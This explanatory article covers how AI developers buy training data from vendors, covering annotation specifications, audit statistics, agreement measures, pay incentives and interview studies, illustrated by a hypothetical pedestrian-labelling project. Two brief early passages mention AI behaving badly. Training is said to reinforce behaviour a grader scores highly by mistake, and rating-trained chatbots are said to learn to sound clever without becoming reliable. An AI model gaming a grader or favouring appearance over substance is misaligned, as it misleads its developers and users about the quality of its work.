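# Managing external data vendors for AI training: task specifications, annotation quality and reward iteration

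## What AI developers buy from data vendors and how a project runs

A data vendor is an outside company that recruits and manages people, or builds software tasks, to produce training or test data for an AI developer (the buyer). Annotation is the work of adding human judgement to data by labelling it, ranking it, correcting it or writing it from scratch. Annotators include casual online workers, vendor employees, and lawyers, doctors or engineers on short contracts. The buyer sets out what it wants from them in a task specification, a document of rules, examples and acceptance criteria.

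### How human judgement trains a model

The simplest way to use annotation is to train a model to imitate it. Engineers give the model many inputs, each with an answer from a person, and adjust the model until its answers match. A system that finds pedestrians in photographs learns from photographs where annotators have drawn boxes around pedestrians. A chatbot can learn from questions paired with good replies that annotators wrote.

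Imitation works less well where nobody can write down one right answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asks readers to choose between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, a choice that no fact can settle. People find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so in training on human preferences, annotators compare pairs of answers. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes any answer and outputs a number, called the reward, that predicts how much people would like it. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the main model produces many answers and the training algorithm shifts it towards those that received higher rewards.

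The reward comes from a grader, which is the test, program, model or person that scores an attempt. For code, the grader can run the code and check the output. Training strengthens whatever behaviour the grader scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

### The products

For a long time, "data outsourcing" meant labeling pictures and text, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the industry. An image label may be one word for the whole picture, a box around each object, or an outline of an object.

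For chatbots, developers mainly buy written answers, corrections of poor answers, and comparisons between answers. An annotator who compares two replies usually marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points because an even number rules out a tie, although engineers then reduced each mark to a choice of A or B before training. The preferred reply may still be wrong, since the annotator only judges which of the two is better. Comparisons also go out of date quickly. Lambert explains that they help most when the replies come from the model being trained or a closely related model, so a buyer cannot stockpile them as it can photographs or written answers.

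A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about the people who do this work, says demand grew because developers worried that chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable. Programming was the exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers began paying professionals to write down what makes work in their field good. On one project, several hundred people made up questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal, and a single task took hours.

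An RL environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores that engineers use to train it. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, divides an environment into worlds (the documents and messages of a realistic project), apps (working copies of common office software) and tasks (an instruction plus a grader) in Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. For a legal environment, lawyers from large firms wrote up a scenario from a real case and outlined the files and e-mails that a legal team would hold. Mercor put this material into imitation office software. In one task, the model had to work out an oil-tanker company's maximum liability, and its answer was scored against a rubric. A trajectory is the full record of the model's steps in one attempt at a task.

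Mercor builds environments to order at a price per task, sells ready-made sets to several customers at once, and, less often now, hires out experts by the hour. Other vendors sell records of real work. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate on a $3.7m seed* (Dina, 2026) describes one that sells developers the actual records of businesses to train AI agents.

### From simple labelling to specialists

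Foody says demand changed in about 2024. Before then, by his account, developers mostly bought answers and comparisons from low-skilled crowds. Afterwards they wanted teams of experts, and during 2025 they wanted environments with imitation software. Foody sells both expert teams and environments, which is a reason for caution, but Lambert gives an explanation from the buyer's side that fits his account. Within a year or two of GPT-4, language models wrote better answers than people did, at far lower cost. People moved to the work that models still did badly, chiefly writing prompts and setting tasks at the edge of the models' ability. Foody makes a similar point about rubrics. A model that drafts criteria for its own mistakes may get half the criteria wrong, which is too much noise to train on.

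Pay has moved in the same direction. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Such rates are a poor guide to ordinary earnings, though. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is roughly $133 each per day, though many of them presumably work only part of the day.

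Mercor has the most public figures of any vendor. In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and had more than five million experts in its network. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. Roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. These revenue figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which names Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI as Mercor's main rivals. Scale AI is valued at $29 billion, and Meta holds a 49% non-voting stake in it (新浪财经, *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官*, 2026). It is turning towards corporate and government customers,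 and *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports job losses in the team that serves AI developers. China has its own vendors, including UniPat, but its six largest AI developers also spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026). These figures mix revenue, valuation and spending, so they can't be added together to give the size of the whole market.

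### One project, step by step

In a hypothetical project, a company that makes driver-assistance software wants a model that finds pedestrians in images from car-mounted cameras. It has 400,000 street images showing about two million people, and it wants a box around each person with the label "pedestrian" or "cyclist". In 6,000 cases, the person is walking and pushing a bicycle.

Much of what follows draws on *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide that came out of a workshop of more than 30 annotation managers at Bloomberg, the financial-data company. The participants rated practices by importance but did not test whether the practices produce better labels, so the guide is evidence of what experienced managers believe.

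The buyer makes nearly all the decisions at the start of a project. Tseng and colleagues recommend involving three people: a product manager who knows what users require, an engineering manager who will build the model, and an annotation manager who will run the day-to-day labelling. Together they decide what the data is for, how to sample it, which labels to use and who should do the labelling. Anonymous crowdworkers are cheap and can start quickly. Vendors take longer to engage, but they can sign confidentiality agreements and handle more complex tasks. Lambert says vendors are often short of labour and favour customers with large budgets or famous names.

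Once the contract is in place, the buyer and vendor agree on the specification. The Bloomberg managers recommend that one person own the document and that it show ordinary cases, rare cases and counter-examples. The street project's specification defines a pedestrian as a person on foot and a cyclist as a person with a bicycle. Somebody pushing a bicycle fits both definitions and is an edge case, an item that the specification does not clearly settle.

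A pilot should catch this. Several testers independently label the same small set of items, and where their labels differ, the annotation manager asks each of them how they read the rules. The buyer then decides whether the specification is ready. But a pilot of 500 street images would contain only seven or eight people pushing bicycles among about 2,500 people, and a few disagreements are easy to mistake for carelessness.

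The vendor then recruits and trains annotators, ideally from the specification itself. Trainers can check annotators' answers immediately by using gold items, which have a trusted answer. Vendors sometimes keep their own notes for newcomers alongside the buyer's document. Tseng and colleagues accept this from vendors with a long record of good work, provided the buyer reviews the notes. Without that review, a team leader with 60% of the annotators might write "pushing a bike: pedestrian" while another, with the remaining 40%, writes "bike visible: cyclist". The two teams would then label a person pushing a bike differently.

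During production, the annotators work through the full set. The Bloomberg guide recommends that at least 5% of items be gold and that annotators be unable to tell which. Gold items would reveal the split between the teams only if whoever prepared them had already noticed the question. An annotator in doubt should set the item aside and wait for a written ruling, perhaps within a day. But some buyers measure consistency by giving the same item to several people, and managers on those projects have to discourage questions because a shared ruling would distort the measurement.

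Annotators may also lack the information they need to settle doubtful cases. A writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya worked on a Mercor project whose managers referred only to "the client". They didn't tell her whose model she was training or what the project was for, and they cancelled it within days. This secrecy protects the buyer's plans, but it goes against the Bloomberg managers' advice to consider explaining the end goal. If annotators knew that the street labels would help a car predict how fast someone will cross the road, they would have a reason to group a person pushing a bicycle with people walking. If they have only the two definitions, they must guess or follow the team leader.

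Before delivery, the vendor's reviewers check and correct the labels, which is known as internal quality assurance. In the street project, each reviewer works from the same note as the team under review, so the checking makes labels more consistent within each team but does not resolve the conflict between teams. In the delivered data, 3,600 people pushing bicycles are labelled as pedestrians and 2,400 as cyclists, even though every annotator followed instructions. Unless the contract or the labelling software gives the buyer more access, it receives only the finished labels, without the side notes, the annotators' questions, the time spent on each item or the reviewers' changes.

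The buyer's external audit, its own check of the delivered data, can also miss the problem. A random sample of 1,000 labels would include about three people pushing bicycles. Even if the buyer counts all 2,400 "cyclist" labels as errors, they are only 0.12% of the two million, so the delivery looks excellent. Comparing annotators reveals the problem, because two picked at random from the workforce would agree about a person pushing a bicycle only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). This is why Tseng and colleagues advise managers to review disagreements first. They also recommend checking some of the agreed items, since annotators can share a mistake.

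The buyer has to choose a rule before the vendor can correct the labels. If people pushing bicycles count as pedestrians, all the wrong labels are among the cyclists, and reviewers need to recheck only that group. If they count as cyclists, reviewers have to recheck the pedestrians, probably a far larger group. The buyer and vendor may disagree about who pays for this work, because the vendor did what the specification allowed. Lambert describes a worse recurring pattern, in which vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

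The data then goes into training, which for preference data overlaps with collection. Lambert sketches a contract of about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to throw away a larger share of those batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. A team whose training software isn't ready can't tell the vendor what to change while there is still time, and Lambert thinks buyers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model used. This is one practitioner's account of a part of the field that he calls opaque. 虎嗅网 reports that buyers in China have grown stricter and now calculate the return on a purchase, run ablations (training with and without the data and comparing the results), and blacklist vendors whose data is a mess. An ablation on the street images would probably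 not reveal 2,400 inconsistent labels, at least if the buyer looked only at average accuracy.

The last step is revising the specification. The Bloomberg guide distinguishes updates, which clarify a rule and leave earlier labels valid, from modifications, which change a rule and make some earlier labels wrong. Everyone responsible for the project should approve a modification, taking into account the cost of relabelling. Adding "A person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian" is a modification, although it reads like an update, because 40% of the annotators had been following the opposite rule. The buyer needs to record the date the change took effect to know which deliveries to recheck.

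## How a buyer can estimate quality from samples, agreement and pay terms

The buyer in the street project received 2,400 wrong labels that a random audit would probably have missed. A buyer can use basic statistics to work out in advance what a check can detect, and simple economics to estimate how a vendor will respond to it. Nearly all of these results come from arithmetic or proof, so they hold only if people label in the way the calculations assume.

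### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 items drawn at random from a delivery and finds six errors. The estimated error rate is 3%, but another 200 items could easily have contained three errors or ten. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. One common choice is the Wilson interval. With n items checked, an observed error rate p, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

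(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a buyer finds six errors in a sample of 200 items, the 95% Wilson interval for the vendor's error rate is about 1.4% to 6.4%. If the contract allows 5% errors, the buyer can't tell whether the vendor has met it. The textbook shortcut is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the sample error rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives 0.6% to 5.4% here, and a range of zero width when the sample has no errors. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise against the shortcut for low error rates and prefer an exact interval, which is about 1.1% to 6.4% for this sample.

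A delivery can contain many errors even if a sample from it has none. If 1% of a large delivery is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 items without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A buyer who finds no errors in 300 items therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 1%, which would mean 20,000 wrong labels in the street project. The upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of items checked without finding an error, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean items.

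Often the buyer only needs to decide whether to accept a batch or send it back, not estimate its error rate. Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling for this. The two sides agree on a sample size and a maximum number of errors, which together determine the vendor's risk of having a good batch rejected and the buyer's risk of accepting a bad one. If the buyer checks 200 random items from a large batch and accepts it when at most six have errors, the buyer will wrongly reject a batch with 2% errors about 11% of the time and accept one with 5% errors about 12% of the time.

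Acceptance sampling can also save work, because a reviewer who checks items one by one can stop once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a dataset of labelled names in which 6.4% of sentences contained an error. Under their strict settings, estimating the error rate took at least 803 inspections, while a reviewer who could stop early needed about 92 to reach a decision. The saving was smaller on a dataset of film reviews, whose 2% error rate fell between the rates the plan counted as good and bad. There the reviewer needed about 462 inspections, compared with at least 992 to estimate the error rate.

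These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors cluster. An annotator who misreads one dark photograph may mislabel every person in it, so Klie and colleagues recommend sampling whole images instead of individual boxes. If each image contains five people and the errors within an image have a correlation of 0.25, a sample of 1,000 boxes gives an estimate about as precise as 500 independent boxes would (1,000 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.25)).

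*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Only 18% of those that used human annotators reported an error rate. The median audit covered 200 items, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. The survey cites TACRED, a dataset about relations between the people and organisations named in a sentence, as a warning. Its creators checked 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later checked the whole dataset and found that 23.9% were wrong.

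The confidence interval for 6.7% of 300 items runs only from about 4% to 10%, so chance can't explain most of the gap, although the survey presents the result as a warning about small samples. More likely, the two groups of checkers disagreed about what counted as an error, or the first group missed many errors. A larger sample doesn't correct for a reviewer who shares the annotators' misreading, or for a faulty automatic grader in an RL environment.

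### Sampling rare cases separately

People pushing bicycles make up only 0.3% of the street project's labels, so a simple random sample would include too few of them to assess. Stratified sampling addresses this by dividing the data into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate sample from each. If the buyer checks 200 people pushing bicycles and counts "cyclist" as an error, it should find about 80 errors. The confidence interval for the group's error rate is then roughly 33% to 47%, so the buyer can be sure there is a problem with these labels.

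To estimate the overall error rate, the buyer must weight each stratum by its true share of the data. Suppose it also checks 800 other labels and finds 16 errors, or 2%. The overall estimate is 0.003 × 40% + 0.997 × 2%, or about 2.1%. Dividing the 96 total errors by the 1,000 items checked would give 9.6%, because bicycles are overrepresented in the sample. A buyer that cares about rare cases should also set a separate error limit for each important stratum, since errors in a rare stratum barely change the average.

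The buyer also needs a way to find the rare items before anyone has labelled them correctly. Here it could use existing software to find images in which a bicycle overlaps a person, but that only works for cases somebody has already thought of.

### What agreement measures

Another way to check labels is to have two people label the same items independently and count how often they match. This needs no trusted answers. But people also match by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

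κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose two annotators screen 1,000 chatbot replies, each calls 95% of them "safe", and they agree on 92%. By chance they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. It is low because each annotator flagged 50 replies as unsafe, but only 10 of those were the same replies. The 92% agreement is misleading for a buyer who wants the data to teach a model what is unsafe.

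Accurate annotators can still get a low kappa when one label dominates (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014, *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*). If 95% of replies are safe and two annotators are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on 82% of items but kappa is only about 0.25. A contract that requires a kappa of 0.8 may therefore be impossible to meet on one dataset and easy on another. Klie and colleagues' survey describes the usual cut-offs as arbitrary, and about half of the papers that reported agreement did not explain what the number meant.

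High agreement is more dangerous than low agreement because it can come from shared mistakes. Suppose two annotators are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of items, and about 6% of the agreed answers are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every item, and 20% of the agreed answers are wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to label names in text, where annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names.

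Some practical guides, however, such as *Text Annotation Handbook* (Stollenwerk, 2023), treat high agreement as a stand-in for high data quality. In one workflow the handbook describes, two people label each item and the whole group settles their conflicts, so a mistake they both make never comes up for discussion. In the street project, members of either team would agree almost perfectly with each other on how to label people pushing bicycles.

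### Boxes and outlines

Two annotators rarely draw the same box, so image projects need a measure of how closely two regions match. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the regions share divided by the total area they cover. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If two regions each have an area of 100 and share 80, they cover 120 in total. IoU is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67, and Dice is 160 ÷ 200, or 0.80.

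Dice is higher than IoU unless the regions match perfectly or don't overlap at all, so a specification that requires "75% overlap" has to name the measure. These two boxes would pass on Dice and fail on IoU. A single threshold is also much harder to meet for distant pedestrians than for near ones, because shifting a box sideways by two pixels lowers IoU to 0.96 if the box is 100 pixels wide and to 0.67 if it is 10 pixels wide.

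Neither measure accounts for the label. A perfectly drawn box around a person pushing a bicycle scores 1.0 whether it is marked "pedestrian" or "cyclist". If an annotator misses a person, there is no box to measure. The buyer therefore has to count missed objects and wrong labels separately.

### Combining labels by majority vote

Buyers who pay for several labels per item usually keep the most common one. If three annotators are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. If each annotator is 80% accurate, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4%, so the majority vote is 89.6% accurate.

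The gain from voting depends on how independent the labelers' errors are. If all three always make the same mistakes, the second and third labels add nothing and accuracy stays at 80%. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock predictions from three language models, includes a formal model of partly correlated errors. Under its assumptions, the vote's accuracy falls to about 84.3% at an error correlation of 0.25 and to 81.6% at 0.5. Other kinds of dependence would give somewhat different figures.

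A related formula converts correlated labels into an equivalent number of independent ones. If the errors of n annotators have an average correlation of γ, their labels are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent labels. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that this number can never exceed 1/γ, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand annotators are worth only about ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Human annotators may be more varied than language models, but those trained by the same team leader probably have correlated errors too.

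When a specification misleads most annotators, adding votes makes the labels less accurate. Suppose its wording leads 60% of annotators to the wrong answer on a certain kind of item. A majority vote of three annotators gets such an item wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 gets it wrong about 98% of the time. The buyer pays for 101 labels per item when these items needed a ruling on the correct answer.

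### Estimating accuracy without known answers

A majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each person's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. They developed it for patient records, and it remains the standard alternative to voting. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, lay out the steps:

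1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare every annotator's labels with the provisional answers, and record how often that person gives each label to items of each class. Also record how common each class is.
3. Use these rates to work out, for every item, how probable each answer is. The score for a class is its share of all items, multiplied by each annotator's probability of giving the label they gave if the item belonged to that class. Dividing by the total of the scores turns them into probabilities.
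4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter give a small example of step 3, which reads more easily with "unsafe" and "safe" in place of their numbered categories. One item in five is unsafe, and three annotators have the following records:

| Annotator | Calls unsafe items "unsafe" | Calls safe items "unsafe" | Label on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
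| A | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| B | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| C | 90% | 20% | Safe |

The score for "unsafe" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. The score for "safe" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The item therefore has only an 11% chance of being unsafe, although two of the three annotators said it was. The chance is low because A and B often raise false alarms, while C rarely misses an unsafe item.

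Dawid-Skene does best when annotators make different errors on different classes. In simulations of this case for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), with three labels per item, it recovered 88.1% of the true answers, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. When the errors did not depend on the class and no annotator was worse than chance, its lead shrank to about three percentage points.

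*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the assumptions that annotators behave the same way throughout and that, for a given true answer, their errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues defend independence on the grounds that crowdworkers generally don't know one another, but a vendor's employees may share an office, a trainer and a set of notes. If 60% of them follow a mistaken note, the algorithm treats their answer as correct and lowers the ratings of the 40% who were right. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving annotators their items in different orders so that neighbours never work on the same item at once, but that won't help if they all had the same training.

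Gold items can anchor the estimates. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for audio-visual models, fixed the answers to its gold items and used each annotator's record on them as the starting point. Other methods estimate the dependence directly, such as the one for AI judges in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). Dataset builders have been slow to adopt any of these methods. Klie and colleagues' survey found 68 papers that used majority voting and two that used Dawid-Skene, and one team that tried a probabilistic method got better results from voting. A buyer that receives only merged labels cannot use the alternatives to voting, because they require a record of who gave each label.

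### What different pay terms reward

These checks happen after the work is done, whereas pay terms affect how people do it. The Bloomberg managers believed that payment per item may encourage speed and a flat rate with quality targets may encourage care. To see why, suppose labour costs the vendor $10 an hour, and an annotator can either work carefully, at two minutes per item with 3% errors, or hurry, at 90 seconds per item with 8% errors.

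| | Careful | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Items per hour | 30 | 40 |
| Errors per hour | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Vendor's hourly profit at $0.50 per item | $5 | $10 |
| Vendor's hourly profit at $15 per hour | $5 | $5 |

When the buyer pays per item, hurrying doubles the vendor's profit. The buyer could deduct money for errors, but if it checks only 5% of items, it finds 0.16 errors per hour of hurried work and 0.045 per hour of careful work. For careful work to be more profitable, the deduction would have to exceed $43 per error found, on items that cost 50 cents each. Rejecting whole batches is a more practical threat, but it exposes the vendor to bad luck in the sample, and a sensible vendor will charge for that risk.

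Hourly payment removes the vendor's incentive to rush, but the vendor earns more by billing more hours, so the buyer needs to set a minimum pace as well as an accuracy target. Annotators may still have a reason to rush, because a vendor that bills by the hour can pay them by the item. Tseng and colleagues warn against pay rates that force people to rush to earn a living wage.

### Gold items and how people game them

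Gold items let a buyer tie pay to accuracy without reviewing everything. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model an annotator who gets a basic wage plus a bonus for passing a test based on gold items. If effort stayed the same, a longer test would soon make the result nearly certain. But an annotator who knows that the test has become more precise needs a smaller safety margin, so effort falls towards the level needed to pass. In the worst case, the variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 100 gold items to 400 cuts the variance by a little more than half. The proof assumes an annotator who weighs effort against pay quite precisely, but the practical lesson that a buyer should set the pass mark at the quality it wants seems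 sound.

Short tests are unfair to individual annotators, and bonuses based on them will partly reward luck. An annotator who gets 36 of 40 gold items right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 77% to 96%.

Gold items also fail to measure quality if annotators can recognise them. The items may look tidier than ordinary ones or recur often, and annotators can share lists of them. Suppose a group recognises 80% of the gold items and gets 99% of those right, but gets only 70% of everything else right. It will score 93% on gold items overall. The buyer can detect this by auditing the same annotators' ordinary items and comparing the two scores. Tseng and colleagues recommend adding new gold items regularly, and using a higher proportion of them when annotators are inexperienced or most items need no label.

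Liu and colleagues tested whether disguising gold items matters, using 90 people recruited online to compare chatbot answers. The disguised items were ordinary comparisons with a clear winner, while the others contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. People who passed the disguised items did better on the rest of the work than people who failed them, and this gap was smaller for the items with instructions. Disguised items were therefore better at identifying good annotators, but the experiment did not show that they made anyone try harder.

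Liu and colleagues use a reward model to choose the test comparisons with the most certain answers, because a doubtful answer can't fairly decide anyone's pay. Those are also the easiest comparisons. The test can therefore catch people who aren't paying attention, but a buyer learns little from it about how they handle edge cases, such as a person pushing a bicycle, because the selection excludes them.

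### Competition on price and a shared scorecard

Buyers can compare prices before they sign a contract, but they discover the quality months later, if at all. Greene (2021), in *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation*, argues that this produces a "race to the bottom". Vendors that train annotators properly and pay them for time spent asking questions have higher costs, and a project team that prefers such a vendor has to justify the choice to a purchasing department. Some competitors lower their prices by taking shortcuts or treating annotators badly. Greene, who worked at Adobe, argues from experience and provides no data on prices or label quality.

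His remedy is a voluntary scorecard that all buyers could use. It covers 15 areas and describes up to four levels of practice in each: excellent, good, poor and unacceptable. A single "unacceptable" should usually rule a vendor out. These are some of the extremes:

| Area | Excellent | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Full-time salary with benefits | Payment per item that comes to less than a local living wage |
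| Questions | Annotators ask and get answers inside the labelling tool, in paid time | Annotators have no way to ask |
| Accuracy | Frequent manual review of random samples, with intervals around the estimates | No accuracy figure for the task, or no explanation of how the vendor calculated it |
| Merging labels | Takes account of each annotator's past accuracy | One person's opinion settles some items |
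| Delivery | Every label, with the annotator, the time and the version of the instructions | Merged labels only |

Greene rates regular gold items as merely "good" and reliance on majority voting alone as "poor", which fits the statistics. Some of the other standards are expensive. Labelling all two million boxes in the street project a second time would roughly double the labelling bill, though Greene allows single labels from annotators who have proved reliable. Nobody has shown that vendors with high scores deliver better labels, and measuring what a vendor's own checks add takes a controlled experiment. The delivery row is probably the most useful one to write into a contract. If the street project's buyer had received the individual labels and the version of the instructions used for each, it could have seen that the two teams were following different rules.

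## Why task specifications fail: interviews and workplace studies

In the street project, a person pushing a bicycle fitted the definitions of both "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Better definitions would have helped, but annotators also need to know what the labels are for, what counts as one unit of work, which rule comes first when two conflict, and what to do when they can't tell. They need examples of what does and doesn't belong in each class, and the vendor needs to know how the buyer will judge a delivery. The specification also needs a version number so that both sides can work out later which rules applied to which labels.

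Real specifications divide this material in different ways. Kognic's *Annotation Instructions*, a help page from a Swedish labelling company, separates the list of things to label from a guideline document on how to label them, such as whether a box around a car includes the side mirrors. Kitware's *MEVA Annotation Definitions*, written for video of people's activities, adds special examples to its definitions and has a catch-all class for objects that fit nowhere else. A new specification for the street project could fit all the parts on half a page:

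| Part | Street project, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The labels help a driver-assistance system predict how fast a person might cross the road. |
| Unit of work | One image. Draw a box around every person at least 20 pixels tall. Box only the visible part of the person and leave out the bicycle. |
| Definitions | Pedestrian: a person on foot. Cyclist: a person riding a bicycle. |
| Decision rules, in order | 1. If you can't see whether a person is sitting on a bicycle, choose "unclear". 2. A person sitting on a bicycle is a cyclist, even if it is standing still. 3. Everyone else is a pedestrian. |
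| Examples | Pedestrian: a woman pushing a bicycle. Not a pedestrian: a rider waiting at a red light with one foot on the ground. |
| Edge cases | Do not box reflections, people on posters or people inside vehicles. |
| "Unclear" | Give a reason. A reasoned "unclear" does not count as an error. |
| Acceptance | At most six errors in 200 random boxes, and at most six in 200 boxes of people touching a bicycle. An error is a wrong label or an IoU below 0.7 with the reviewer's box. In 100 whole images, at most 2% of people missed. |
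| Version | Store the version number with every label. |

The specification can be tested on three difficult images. In the first, a parked van hides the lower half of a woman with a bicycle, so she could be riding or walking. Under the first rule, she is labelled "unclear" and the box covers only her upper half. Waymo uses the same rule about visible parts for the camera images in its driving data. Without it, one careful annotator might box only the visible half, while another might guess where her feet are and box her whole body. The IoU of those two boxes would be only 0.5.

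The second image shows a man on an electric scooter. He isn't sitting on a bicycle, so every annotator would label him a pedestrian, but he moves more like a cyclist, and the buyer wants to predict speed. Real projects label this case differently. Scale AI's labelling documentation has a "Pedestrian with Object" category that covers people on scooters as well as people pushing bicycles. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a driving dataset, limits pedestrians to people travelling on foot and puts electric scooters in a class of small personal vehicles. A buyer who assumes one convention may get labels that follow the other.

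In the third image, a father is pushing a bicycle with his child in the rear seat. Under the rules, he is a pedestrian and the child is a cyclist, even though they are moving together at walking pace. The order of the rules determines the label but defeats the purpose of the data. High agreement between annotators would hide both this problem and the scooter problem, so the buyer has to find such cases by testing the rules on difficult images before production starts.

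### What people in the car industry report

In *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) investigated why specifications go wrong in automated driving. ("RE" is requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what a system must do.) They held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations in Europe, including a carmaker, its suppliers and an annotation firm. They identified five problems from the answers.

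Edge cases, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. The public driving dataset nuScenes avoids that question by giving construction workers their own class, with 9,161 boxes compared with 208,240 for ordinary adults, according to *data card nuScenes*. People in wheelchairs also have their own class, with 503 boxes. Separate classes preserve these distinctions, but someone has to think of them in advance.

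Ambiguity was the second problem. Annotators told to mark only the visible parts of an object can disagree about what is visible. One quality expert argued that unambiguous requirements are impossible because images themselves are ambiguous.

Requirements also change during a project. One interviewee described adding a new property and sending finished batches back for correction. Another could not trace which version of the annotations caused which fault.

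The fourth problem was that people applied the same rules differently. A supervisor may change a correct label because he reads the instructions differently from the annotator. Finally, money, time and skilled people were scarce. Under deadline pressure, one team cut its manual checks from 10% of the work to 5%, and some teams could label only 20% of the data they had collected.

According to Saeeda and colleagues, unclear requirements lead annotators to work inconsistently, which lowers the quality of the data and in turn makes the car's perception system less reliable. For example, if the rules don't cover a pedestrian who is mostly hidden behind a van, some annotators may draw a box around the person while others don't. The model then learns from contradictory examples and may recognise such a person too late.

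Interviews are a good way to discover a mechanism like this, because the people involved know about hand-overs and shortcuts that leave no trace in the finished data. But interviews can't show how large the effect is, and this study didn't compare models trained on labels made under clear and vague rules. The figure of 16 out of 19 is how often a subject came up in conversation, not how often it damaged a project. Interviewees may also blame problems on others, with annotation firms citing poor instructions and buyers citing poor labelling.

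One data scientist in the study, who worked at a supplier of safety software, estimated that repairing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as proper labelling would have cost at the start. No accounts support the estimate, and it is unclear whether it refers to each faulty item or the whole job. If it refers to each item, it gives a rough way to compare vendors. Suppose careful labelling costs $1 per item and needs no repairs, a cheaper vendor charges 70 cents, and each repair costs $3. The cheaper vendor costs more overall if more than 10% of its items need repair.

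*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a second paper based on the same interviews, lists 18 types of error. It also describes how a carmaker's requirements may pass through several companies and be incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. Four industry experts reviewed the list and found it useful as a checklist. However, the researchers started with 64 candidate problems and dropped those that came up three times or fewer, which is a reasonable way to find common problems but could discard a rare and dangerous one.

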